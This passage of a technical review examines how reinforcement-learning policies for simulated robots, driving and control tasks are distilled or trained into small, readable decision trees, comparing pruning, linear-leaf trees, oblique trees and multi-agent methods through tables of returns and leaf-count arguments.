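*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a 2026 manuscript by Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic that is still under revision, covers three simulated robots and seven smaller tasks. They recorded the actions of ten trained networks and fitted a tree with at most 1,024 leaves to each network's actions. In the table, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 are standard training algorithms for continuous actions.

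| Task | Actions | Teacher trained with | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | discrete | PPO | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Cart-pole | discrete | PPO | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| LunarLander | discrete | PPO | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| MountainCar | discrete | DQN | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| LunarLander | continuous | SAC | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| MountainCar | continuous | SAC | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
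| Pendulum | continuous | PPO | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | continuous | TD3 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Half-cheetah | continuous | SAC | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | continuous | SAC | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The half-cheetah tree kept 56% of its teacher's return and the Walker2d tree kept 46%, while the tree for Swimmer, a jointed robot that moves through fluid, lost nothing. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused the two large losses, but they don't explain the Swimmer result. Swimmer may be easier because it has only two motors, while the other robots have six each. A good stroke may also consist mostly of pushing each joint as hard as possible one way and then the other, which a tree can do with very few distinct output values.

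The spread in return on Walker2d is more than half of the tree's average. Episodes end when the walker falls, so it probably walks well in some and falls early in others. Half-cheetah's episodes don't end early, so its tree lost return by running more slowly.

Both trees would still count as successes in a study that reported only whether a task was solved. For Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic set the threshold at 1,500, which a robot can reach by staying upright for 1,000 steps and earning an average of 0.5 per step for moving forward. The Walker2d tree passes this threshold with less than half of its teacher's return. The half-cheetah tree also passes the benchmark's usual threshold of 4,800.

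### A classifier for continuous actions

Ringer and Tokic name scikit-learn's `DecisionTreeClassifier` as the student and mention no exception for continuous actions. This classifier picks one label from a fixed list and stops with an error if the targets are continuous numbers. They must therefore have either rounded the torques to a list of allowed values or used a regression tree, which outputs the average torque in each leaf.

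The choice affects how to interpret the losses. Rounding causes a loss that depends on how coarse the list is and would remain even with unlimited leaves. Averaging has the problem suspected earlier in Marton and colleagues' Pendulum trees, where a leaf that contains strong pushes in both directions outputs a weak one. Without knowing whether actions were rounded or averaged, we can't attribute the 44% loss on half-cheetah to the number of leaves alone.

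Ringer and Tokic also don't say whether their trees use tests that compare two variables. INTERPRETER, from which they take their distillation procedure, allows such tests.

### Three ways to prune a tree

Ringer and Tokic then shrank the trees with three pruning methods. All three replace a test with a single leaf when both leaves under it give the same action.

Max-depth pruning cuts the original tree off at a chosen depth and replaces each removed branch with a leaf that gives the most common action among that branch's training examples.

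Max-impurity pruning turns a node into a leaf when most of its examples have the same action. If 95% of the examples at a node are labeled "left" and 5% are labeled "right", the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.095, so a limit of 0.1 would turn the node into a leaf that always goes left. This is harmless unless the other 5% are critical states. Neither method uses return to choose where to prune.

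The third method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), does:

1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes and measure the return again.
3. If the return has fallen too far, restore the batch, split it in half and try each half separately.
4. Clean up the tree, count the visits again and repeat until every further removal costs too much.

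The check in step 3 matters because a rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a fall. Two limits apply to how far the return may drop, one for each step and one for the whole process. According to the text, the return must stay above the stricter limit, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses the looser one, which would let small losses add up until the return drops below the overall limit.

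DACP did best on most tasks. On cart-pole, its last step cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of return. On most tasks, the return fell gradually as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply. For half-cheetah and Walker2d, the paper shows the pruned trees' returns only as curves, so there are no exact figures for trees small enough to read.

### Fewer leaves, higher return

For continuous LunarLander, the paper lists the returns at selected steps of DACP. These are some of them:

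| Leaves | Return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 769 | 230.6 ± 110.2 | 88% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 64% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70% |

As the tree gets smaller, its return falls to about half of the teacher's and then recovers. The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, so at least 43 of the 99 points lost at 126 leaves are extraction loss, ignoring sampling error.

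The spreads are so large that the craft must be landing well in some episodes and crashing in others. The 78% at 32 leaves is also a lucky result, the best of five trees with 29 to 33 leaves that average 71%. Still, trees small enough to read lose roughly a quarter to a third of the return, much less than expected from the results at 116 to 126 leaves.

### Why the half-cheetah results differ

VIPER lost 4% of the return on half-cheetah and the tree in the pruning study lost 44%, but the experiments differed in tree size, distillation method and teacher. VIPER's tree had nearly five times as many leaves as the pruning study allowed. VIPER's 2018 teacher had a return of 4,189, while the pruning study's 2026 teacher had a return of 8,898 and presumably ran with a faster gait that leaves less room for error.

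The tree with the larger loss still earned the higher return, 5,023, which is more than VIPER's teacher earned. Neither study distilled one teacher with both methods at both sizes, so the effects of teacher, method and size cannot be separated. In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, students on simulated robots averaged only 0.1 to 0.3 in normalised return. This suggests that large losses are common, although the average includes many very small students.

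### Putting a formula in each leaf

Letting each leaf calculate its action avoids the staircase. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), which combine ordinary axis-aligned tests with linear leaves. An engineer decides in advance how many state variables each leaf formula may use. During training, each leaf has a score for every variable and uses only the highest-scoring ones. The straight-through trick that SYMPOL later used keeps the tests hard throughout training.

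An ICCT for continuous LunarLander, printed in the extended paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, shows what a linear leaf looks like. It applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0:

- main engine = 2.1 × tilt + 0.2
- side engines = 9.8 × tilt − 0.5

The side-engine command rises from −0.5 at zero tilt to 0.48 at a tilt of 0.1. A tree with constant leaves would need a separate leaf for every level in between. A reader can see that the command grows with the tilt, but has to do arithmetic to work out what the craft will do.

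Paleja and colleagues train ICCTs directly on reward, using SAC and no teacher. They object to distillation because a distilled tree only approximates the network, so it can mislead readers about what the network does. The objection doesn't apply when the tree replaces the network as the policy.

### What linear leaves recover on LunarLander

The extended paper tests continuous LunarLander with different numbers of variables in each leaf formula. Returns are averages over five training runs, and the parameter counts include the numbers that record which variables the tree uses.

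| Policy | Depth | Leaves | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, constant leaves | 5 | 32 | 157 | 192.4 |
| ICCT, one variable per formula | 3 | 8 | 69 | 190.1 |
| ICCT, two variables | 3 | 8 | 101 | 258.4 |
| ICCT, three variables | 3 | 8 | 133 | 275.8 |
| ICCT, all eight variables | 3 | 8 | 165 | 300.5 |
| Network | – | – | 68,610 | 298.5 |

The first and fifth rows make the best comparison because the two trees have nearly the same number of parameters. The one with linear leaves earns 108 points more and matches the network. If a reader can cope with only about 160 parameters, using them for formulas yields a much higher return than using them for extra leaves.

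Three quite different methods produced trees with constant leaves that scored similarly at 32 leaves. The ICCT trained on reward scored 192, a tree distilled from the network with DAgger scored 185, and the pruned tree in Ringer and Tokic's study scored 206. All three scored well below the networks. This looks like representation loss, though nobody has computed the best tree of this size, and a better method might still beat all three.

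The bachelor's thesis *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) suggests that a tree's tests hardly matter here. Hellouin de Menibus trained trees that can switch off their own tests. When the leaf formulas could use all the variables, the tree switched off every test and kept one leaf. That leaf's formula averaged 285.2 over 50 evaluation runs, compared with 287.4 for a network. The policy consists of 18 numbers (eight weights and an offset for each engine) and a function that keeps the commands within their limits.

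The thesis reports worse results for short formulas. Hellouin de Menibus could not get the original ICCT code to run, so he rebuilt the method. The rebuilt version scored 279 when its leaf formulas used all variables, but only 107 with one variable and 78 with two, far below the published 190 and 258. The ten-week project left little time for tuning, so the low scores may be due more to the training than to the trees, but they do show that sparse leaves are harder to train.

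### Distilled trees on driving tasks

The extended ICCT paper also contains some of the best evidence on distillation itself for trees small enough to read. For six tasks with continuous actions, the researchers distilled their largest network into trees with constant leaves, once by plain copying and once with DAgger. Four of the tasks involve driving. In the last three, one controlled car must keep the surrounding traffic flowing smoothly. Leaf counts are in brackets.

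| Task | Network | Plain copy | DAgger copy | ICCT, two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 155 (256) | 777 (32) | 1,000 (4) |
| LunarLander, continuous | 298.5 | −285.5 (256) | 184.7 (32) | 258.4 (8) |
| Lane keeping | 478.2 | −359.0 (256) | 395.2 (16) | 458.5 (16) |
| Ring road, one lane | 121.7 | 123.2 (32) | 121.5 (16) | 121.9 (16) |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,011.9 | 503.2 (256) | 1,249.4 (31) | 1,280.4 (16) |
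| Figure-eight road | 1,104.3 | 831.1 (256) | 1,113.8 (16) | 1,088.6 (16) |

On five of the six tasks, DAgger did far better with at most 32 leaves than plain copying did with 256, so most of the loss from plain copying is extraction loss. Much of the loss blamed on the tree's stepwise actions is therefore due to poor training data. On LunarLander, extraction loss accounts for at least 470 points.

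With DAgger, the small trees lost almost no return on the three traffic tasks. (The network's low average on the multi-lane ring road has a standard error of 141, so some of its five training runs must have gone badly.) The trees did lose return on the tasks that require balancing, landing or steering along a curve, where the right command changes continuously with the state.

On InvertedPendulum, an ICCT with two leaves, each a linear formula that uses all four variables, also scored the full 1,000. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree with constant leaves rocked the pole back and forth on the same task, but the ICCT study did not measure how smoothly the cart moved.

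### Oblique tests with linear leaves

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* also uses richer tests. Its method, DTSemNet, builds a neural network that always picks the same leaf as a hard oblique tree. Each test computes a weighted sum, and the state goes right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. A leaf's score is the total of the absolute values of all these sums, leaving out any test on the leaf's path that sends the state away from that leaf. The network picks the leaf with the highest score.

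For example, suppose a tree's root leads left to leaf A and right to a second test, which leads left to leaf B and right to leaf C. If the root's sum is 2 and the second test's sum is −3 for some state, the state goes right at the root and left at the second test, so it belongs in B. Leaf B scores 2 + 3 = 5. Leaf A scores only 3 because its score leaves out the root's 2, and leaf C scores only 2 because its score leaves out the second test's 3. For any state, only the correct leaf's score includes every term.

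For discrete actions, ordinary gradient descent can train this network without a rounding trick. Continuous actions are harder, because picking a single leaf's formula gives no gradient for adjusting the tests. DTSemNet therefore begins each round of training with a weighted mixture of the four highest-scoring leaves. It then freezes the tests and trains the leaf formulas one leaf at a time. The paper calls this procedure free of approximation, which is too strong, because the mixture is a different policy from the hard tree that follows. However, the reported returns are for the hard tree, so they already include any conversion loss.

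The paper compares several kinds of tree on continuous LunarLander and on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with 24 state variables and four motors. DGT (Dense Gradient Trees) is an earlier method for oblique trees. Tree depths are in brackets.

| Policy | Tests | Leaves | LunarLander, continuous | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTSemNet | oblique | linear | 282.5 (4) | 325.4 (7) |
| DGT | oblique | linear | 267.9 (4) | 244.5 (8) |
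| DGT | oblique | constant | 131.9 (4) | 78.3 (8) |
| ICCT | axis-aligned | linear | 255.6 (4) | 301.3 (6) |
| Network | – | – | 276.1 | 315.3 |
| VIPER | axis-aligned | – | no result | no result |

DTSemNet scores slightly higher than the network on both tasks. However, the researchers limited each network to about as many parameters as the tree, so these networks are not the strongest available. For comparison, the large network in the ICCT study earned 298.5 on LunarLander.

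Linear leaves mattered much more than oblique tests in these results. Switching DGT from constant to linear leaves added 136 points on LunarLander and 166 on BipedalWalker. ICCTs, which have linear leaves but only axis-aligned tests, came within 27 points of DTSemNet on both tasks.

VIPER has no result on either task, so the table contains no distilled tree. The nearest comparison is LunarLander with discrete actions, where depth-5 trees averaged 252.5 from DTSemNet and 86.7 from VIPER, compared with 245 for the network. Part of the difference between the trees comes from DTSemNet's oblique tests, which VIPER's trees lack.

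### The cost in readability

DTSemNet's tree for continuous LunarLander has up to 16 leaves, which is within the readable limit. But each of its 15 tests has eight weights and a threshold, and each leaf has 18 numbers, for a total of 423 numbers. For BipedalWalker, a full tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 leaves, with nearly 16,000 numbers. Working out one decision by hand would take 264 multiplications. According to the paper, DTSemNet's return on this task depended little on depth, so a much smaller tree might be enough, but the paper gives no figures for one.

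Linear leaves reduce a tree's readability more than they complicate its verification. Each leaf of an ICCT covers a box-shaped region of states, and a linear formula takes its largest and smallest values at corners of the box. Software can find those corners one variable at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of variables. Oblique tests give the regions slanted sides, so a solver must solve a small optimisation problem for each leaf.

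ICCTs and DTSemNet learn from reward rather than from a teacher, so they have no return gap in the strict sense. Their scores instead limit how much return loss can be attributed to the tree representation itself. A tree with eight linear leaves can match a large network on continuous LunarLander, so if a distillation method fell short with the same kind of tree, the only cause would be its search or training data. There is less evidence for walking robots, since BipedalWalker is the only one in either study. Neither included half-cheetah or Walker2d, where trees with constant leaves lost the most.

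## Whether the loss grows with the number of action dimensions

The loss may grow with the number of action dimensions, the separate values a policy must output at each step, but the published results are not enough to settle the question. Half-cheetah and Walker2d, where trees with constant leaves lost the most return, have six action dimensions each, one per motor. Swimmer, where a tree lost nothing, has two. A simple counting argument leads to the same conclusion, but it rests on assumptions that often fail.

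### The leaf-counting argument

A tree of depth d with constant leaves can output at most 2^d different action vectors, however many motors the robot has. Suppose each motor command lies between −1 and 1, and the tree must stay within 0.25 of the teacher's command. As in the braking example, one motor then requires four leaves, each covering an interval of width 0.5. With two motors, each leaf covers a square with sides of 0.5, so the tree needs 4 × 4 = 16 leaves, and with m motors it needs 4^m.

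| Action dimensions | Leaves for an error of 0.25 | Depth, at least | Largest error with 32 leaves, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.56 |

By this count, a tree of readable size can handle two motors but not three. With six motors, 32 leaves are too few to cover every combination of even two settings per motor, which would take 2⁶ = 64 leaves.

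The same growth occurs when engineers replace a continuous action with a list of discrete ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule that K settings in each of d dimensions make K^d actions. But such a list has to include every combination that might be useful, while a tree needs leaves only for the combinations its teacher uses.

### How many combinations a teacher uses

A running robot repeats roughly the same cycle, so its motor commands trace a closed loop. Covering that loop takes far fewer leaves than covering the whole space of possible actions. If each of six motors sweeps from −1 to 1 and back once per cycle, each travels 4 and all six together travel 24. A leaf stays accurate until some motor has travelled at least 0.5, so about 24/0.5 = 48 constant actions are enough. This number grows in proportion to the number of motors.

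Forty-eight leaves is still a best case. The tree must recognise each stretch of the cycle from the state, and a stretch with slanted boundaries may need several leaves. A robot that stumbles also departs from the cycle, and the tree needs more leaves to handle the recovery.

The same reasoning applies to less regular behaviour. If the teacher's command changes smoothly with the state, the set of commands it uses can't have more dimensions than the set of states it visits. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) derives a bound on the dimension of the set of states for neural policies and finds that the bound holds in practice. It doesn't study trees, so it gives no leaf counts.

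Some teachers also use only a few settings per motor. In bang-bang control, every motor pushes at full strength in one direction or the other. Control theorists showed in the 1950s and 60s that this is the fastest way to reach a target. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) reports that neural policies restricted to these extremes can match the best results of several standard training algorithms. Even ordinary teachers may come close to bang-bang control, because engineers often pass a policy's output through a function that flattens out near −1 and 1, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

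To copy a bang-bang teacher's commands exactly, a tree needs at most four action vectors for Swimmer and 64 for half-cheetah. Sixty-four is above the readable limit but far below 4,096. The half-cheetah tree may need more than 64 leaves, though, because separate regions of the state space may require the same command.

In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020), a simulated four-legged robot with 28 state variables learned to walk using a policy that relied on just ten reference points, called centres. The policy is a mixture, so ten centres are not equivalent to ten leaves of a decision tree. Still, given this result, it seems unlikely that walking robots inherently need thousands of different commands.

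### State variables may matter more

The number of leaves also depends on how the teacher's commands vary with the state. In the earlier estimate for a single motor whose torque depends equally on five variables, a tree needed 100,000 leaves to keep the error to 0.1. A task with one action dimension can therefore be harder for a tree to fit than a task with six.

Some indirect evidence comes from a model that Kohler and colleagues trained in 2025 to predict the simplicity of policies. The number of state variables had an importance of 80.87 for predicting running time and 35.52 for predicting size in bytes, compared with 1.41 and 2.02 for the action dimension.

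Besides predicting simplicity and not return, the model treats two different things as one property. For half-cheetah, the action dimension is 6 because the robot has six motors. For Seaquest, it is 18 because the player chooses one of 18 moves. A list of 18 moves requires a tree to have at most 18 different outputs, while six continuous motors allow infinitely many. (The term "multi-action" causes the same confusion. Qian and colleagues use it for games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the player makes a single choice among nine moves.)

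### What an error in one motor costs

The tolerance of 0.25 is arbitrary, and the leaf count depends heavily on it. For six motors, a tolerance of 0.5 requires 64 leaves and 0.1 requires a million. The right tolerance depends on how much an error reduces the return.

The action value is usually almost flat near a good teacher's command, like the top of a hill, so the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose an error e in one motor reduces the return by c·e² points. If the errors don't interact, the same error in all m motors reduces it by m·c·e². To keep the total loss constant as m goes from one to six, the error per motor must fall from 0.25 to 0.25/√6, or about 0.10. The leaf count for six motors then rises from 4,096 to about 885,000.

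Smoothness therefore helps only if c is small. It must have been small on InvertedPendulum, because Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree replaced a smooth force with jerky pushes and lost no return. The hilltop picture fails in states where a slightly weaker push would make a foot catch the ground and the robot fall. Walking robots are often near such states, so c may be larger for them for reasons unrelated to the number of motors.

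### Results across tasks

The most comparable figures come from Ringer and Tokic's *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which applied the same distillation procedure and limit on leaves to every task. The paper plots the returns of random play but does not list them, so the table gives the share of the teacher's return instead of normalised return. For Pendulum, where returns are negative, the table gives normalised return, assuming that random play earns about −1,200.

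| Task | State variables | Action dimensions | Leaves, at most | Share of teacher's return | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, continuous | 2 | 1 | 1,024 | 100% | Ringer and Tokic |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | 1,024 | 97% (normalised) | Ringer and Tokic |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 1 | 32 | 78% | extended ICCT paper, DAgger |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 1 | 128 | 100% | Al-Tamari and Kadour |
| LunarLander, continuous | 8 | 2 | 1,024 | 90% | Ringer and Tokic |
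| LunarLander, continuous | 8 | 2 | 32 | 78% | Ringer and Tokic |
| LunarLander, continuous | 8 | 2 | 32 | 62% | extended ICCT paper, DAgger |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 1,024 | 100% | Ringer and Tokic |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 1,024 | 56% | Ringer and Tokic |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 4,879 | 96% | Bastani and colleagues |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,024 | 46% | Ringer and Tokic |

At 1,024 leaves, trees kept at least 90% of the return on tasks with one or two action dimensions and about half on tasks with six. However, the tasks with more action dimensions also have more state variables. Every task with one action dimension has at most four state variables, both tasks with two have eight, and both tasks with six have 17. No statistical analysis of these results could separate the effect of action dimensions from that of state variables.

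The six-motor tasks also involve more contact with the ground than the two-motor tasks. Half-cheetah and Walker2d run or walk on legs that strike the ground at every step, while Swimmer moves through fluid and the lander touches down once. The strength of the teacher matters too. The two half-cheetah rows share a task and its six motors but use different teachers and tree sizes, and their losses differ by 40 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between the two-motor and six-motor tasks.

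The table also has no rows for three, four or five action dimensions. Hopper has three motors and BipedalWalker has four, but the RGMDT paper doesn't report the teacher's return on Hopper, and VIPER has no result on BipedalWalker.

Ringer and Tokic's MountainCar trees never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when the limit was 2,048. The leaf limit that may have held back the Walker2d tree therefore made no difference for MountainCar. This suggests that the loss can differ between tasks for simpler reasons than the number of action dimensions.

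### Are continuous tasks easier than discrete ones?

A remark in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* appears to contradict the counting argument. According to the paper, continuous action spaces proved easier to handle than discrete ones. LunarLander exists in both versions, so it allows a fairly direct comparison:

| Tree | Discrete: one of four actions (depth 5) | Continuous: two action dimensions (depth 4) |
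|---|---|---|
| DTSemNet, linear leaves in the continuous version | 252.5 | 282.5 |
| ICCT, linear leaves in the continuous version | −85.0 | 255.6 |
| DGT, linear leaves in the continuous version | 183.6 | 267.9 |
| DGT, constant leaves in both versions | 183.6 | 131.9 |

Every tree with linear leaves did better on the continuous version, but the tree with constant leaves did worse, so the remark applies to linear leaves and doesn't affect the counting argument. The continuous trees were also one level shallower and used a different training algorithm. An earlier version of the work, *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), explains that accurate tests seem less important when each leaf can calculate its action. Its claim that ICCTs match networks covers only tasks with few input variables.

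The same experiments weakly support the counting argument. On continuous LunarLander, which has two action dimensions, DGT's return with constant leaves was 49% of its return with linear leaves. On BipedalWalker, which has four, it was 32%, even though the trees had depth 8 instead of 4. But these trees were trained without a teacher, BipedalWalker also has three times as many state variables, and the returns with constant leaves varied by more than 50 points between training runs.

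Linear leaves make the growth much slower. Paleja and colleagues explain that all action dimensions in an ICCT share the same tests, so each added dimension adds only one formula per leaf. A depth-3 tree for a robot with six motors would have seven tests and 8 × 6 = 48 formulas. If each formula used two variables and an offset, the leaves would contain 144 numbers. That is a lot to read, but doubling the number of motors would only double it.

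### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the number of action dimensions for a distilled tree while keeping everything else the same. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev, 2017) tested agents on tasks with increasing numbers of action dimensions, but the agents were neural networks and the tasks themselves changed.

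An experimenter could easily run a cleaner test by letting a tree control one motor of a half-cheetah while the teacher controls the other five, then giving the tree a second motor, and so on up to six. The state variables, physics and teacher would stay the same throughout. Because some joints may matter more than others, the experimenter would need to average over different choices of motors. Repeating the test at several leaf limits would show whether the number of leaves needed for a given return grows exponentially with the number of motors, in proportion to it, or hardly at all.

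### One tree per motor

The most direct way to avoid exponential growth is to fit a separate tree for each action dimension. Each tree outputs one number, so the leaf counts add instead of multiplying. Covering six motors to within 0.25 takes 6 × 4 = 24 leaves instead of 4,096, if four regions of the state space are enough for each motor.

Neural networks already use separate outputs for each action dimension. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) divides each dimension into K settings and gives each dimension its own probabilities over them. With four settings for each of six motors, the network has 24 outputs. Tavakoli and colleagues give each dimension its own branch, with all branches starting from a shared module. Their results indicate that this module is important for coordinating the branches.

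Separate trees share no structure. Each tree sees the whole state, so perfect copies of the six commands would together make a perfect copy of the teacher, but small errors can put the commands out of step. Suppose two legs must push alternately, and the teacher switches legs when the body's tilt reaches 0.10. If the first leg's tree switches at 0.10 and the second leg's at 0.12, then between those tilts either both legs push or neither does. A single tree whose leaves each hold both commands would switch both legs at once, even if its threshold were slightly wrong.

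Separate trees also leave more work for the reader, even when the total number of leaves stays small:

| Policy for six motors | Leaves, at most | Tests for one decision, at most | Possible action vectors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree of depth 5 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
| Six trees with 5 leaves each | 30 | 24 | 15,625 |
| Six trees of depth 5 | 192 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

In the second row, the total number of leaves stays within the readable limit, but the reader still has to combine six outputs. The large number of possible action vectors makes the trees flexible but also makes the whole policy hard to grasp. None of the studies in the table compares separate trees with a single tree that has the same total number of leaves, so the effect on return is unknown.

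### One tree per agent

*MAVIPER* studies a closely related problem, in which several agents act at once and each needs its own tree. The joint action has one component per agent, much as a robot's action has one per motor. The main difference is that each agent sees only its own observations. The actions are also discrete, so there is no error from rounding a continuous command.

The paper compares two extensions of VIPER. The simpler one, IVIPER, distils one agent at a time while the others keep their neural policies. It treats those other agents as part of the environment, so a tree never learns to cope with its teammates' mistakes. MAVIPER trains the trees together. It repeats VIPER's loop with all the current trees acting at once, and makes two further changes:

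1. The weight of a state is the value that an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do.
2. The trees grow in turn, one level at a time. Before choosing a split, the algorithm predicts what the finished trees of all agents would do, and drops examples where too few of them would act correctly.

Examples are dropped because one agent's correct action may be worthless if its teammates choose the wrong ones. A small tree performs better if it uses its splits on situations the team can handle.

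The experiments used three two-dimensional games, with trees of depth 2, 4 and 6. In physical deception, two defenders try to cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is the real one. In cooperative navigation, three agents spread out over three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested the policies over 100 episodes.

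In the first test, a tree replaced one agent's network while the other agents kept theirs. At depth 6, MAVIPER's trees kept more than 75% of the original team's performance in every game. This percentage isn't corrected for the score of random play, so it may overstate how well the trees did in cooperative navigation, where good and bad policies score fairly similarly. A tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, twice the readable limit. At depth 2, with at most four leaves, MAVIPER's predators still performed close to their teachers' level.

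Replacing a whole team's networks at once tests coordination better than replacing one agent's. In this test, MAVIPER did better than IVIPER for the defenders, and in cooperative navigation at every depth. In predator-prey, it had a clear advantage only for the prey at depth 2 and the predators at depth 4.

MAVIPER's advantage comes from dividing the targets between its two defenders. At depth 4, each defender's tree mostly tested its position relative to one target, and the two usually picked different targets. Both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target, which left the other one uncovered and made the real one easier for the adversary to guess. Against a range of adversaries, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. Removing either the new weights or the prediction step made MAVIPER worse, especially when both defenders used trees.

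Separately fitted trees can therefore lose a lot of return because they coordinate poorly, and joint training can recover much of it without larger trees. Joint training might also help with the motors of a single robot, but the paper doesn't test this. RGMDT's theoretical bound also suggests that adding agents need not cause a large loss, since the bound grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than exponentially.

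### Trees that choose skills

*SkillTree* avoids the problem differently, by having the tree choose one of a small number of learned skills. A neural network then turns that choice into motor commands for the next ten steps. The number of leaves depends on how many skills the task needs and when to switch between them, so adding a motor doesn't directly affect the tree.

The method first trains a neural network to learn the skills from recorded movements by compressing ten-step segments into a table of 8 or 16 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that a second network, the decoder, uses to produce a particular kind of movement. Next, a soft tree learns by reinforcement learning which entry to choose in each situation. Finally, CART distils the soft tree into a hard tree with 64 leaves.

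The researchers tested it on simulated robot arms. In the kitchen tasks, the arm has 60 state variables and 9 action dimensions, and must complete four jobs in order, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. CALVIN has 21 state variables and also involves four jobs. An office-cleaning task has 97 state variables and 8 action dimensions. Scores are the average number of jobs completed.

| Task | Neural policy | CART copy of the neural policy (leaves) | Soft tree choosing skills | Hard tree choosing skills (64 leaves) |
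|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set of jobs | 3.08 | 2.11 (987) | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Kitchen, second set of jobs | 2.82 | 1.16 (981) | 2.58 | 2.52 |
| CALVIN | 2.80 | 1.02 (998) | 1.90 | 2.42 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 (949) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Distilling the soft tree into a hard one lowered scores very little, and on CALVIN it raised the score. Removing failed or mostly failed episodes from the training data raised the hard tree's scores further, to 3.25 on the first kitchen task and 3.00 on CALVIN. On the first kitchen task, a tree with only seven tests completed 3.03 jobs on average.

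The CART copies did far worse even with about 15 times as many leaves. This fits the counting argument, but other factors could also explain the gap. The copies were trained by plain imitation, which often does much worse than DAgger. The neural policy also keeps each skill it picks for ten steps, so its commands depend partly on an earlier choice that is missing from the current state, the tree's only input.

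The tree is small, but it explains only part of the behaviour. The skills have numbers instead of names, and the researchers had to run each one by itself to find out which jobs it could do. The tree shows that the arm will use skill 7 when the kettle is in a certain position, but not what path the arm will take. Verification is limited in the same way. A solver can prove which skill the tree will choose, but whether the arm will hit something on the way depends on the neural decoder.

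## Reports from heating, power grids and teams of agents

Three recent studies distilled controllers for practical tasks rather than benchmarks such as half-cheetah and Pong: heating a house, relieving overloaded power lines and coordinating drones. All three trained and tested their policies in simulation, so none shows how a distilled tree would perform with a faulty sensor or a worn switch.

| Application | Simulator | Teacher | Tests per tree | Main evidence |
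|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | BOPTEST, for building controls | DQN | 3, 7, 15 or 31 | rewards on 14 test days |
| Power grid | Grid2Op | PPO | 99 | rewards in 100 episodes of up to three weeks |
| Team of drones | 20 × 20 grid world | MAPPO, a form of PPO for teams | about 1,800 or 4,200 | fidelity and 18 formal properties |

### Growing a tree for a heat pump

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) describes a controller meant to make decisions that an energy company could explain to its customers. Daikin Europe funded the work and employs Zareh. The state consists of the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest indoor temperature the residents accept. The policy chooses one of five power levels. The reward at each step is −(T + 100E), where T is the increase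 in discomfort and E is the electricity cost.

The students are differentiable trees, whose soft tests become hard ones after training. The usual method fixes the depth and trains all the tests of a full tree together, so changes near the root can make training unstable, as with SYMPOL. Van Puyvelde and colleagues grow the tree one test at a time instead:

1. Train a root test and its two leaves on all the recorded states, so that the leaves' action probabilities come close to the teacher's.
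2. Divide the states between the two branches.
3. For each leaf, measure how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Replace the worst leaf with a new test and two new leaves, and train them only on the states that reach that point. All earlier tests stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree has the permitted number of tests.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a leaf gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each. If the teacher gives the first action a probability of 0.9 in half of the leaf's states and 0.1 in the other half, the divergence is 0.51 in every state, and a test that separates the halves could remove it. If the teacher instead gives each action 0.5 in every state, the divergence is zero and the leaf needs no further test.

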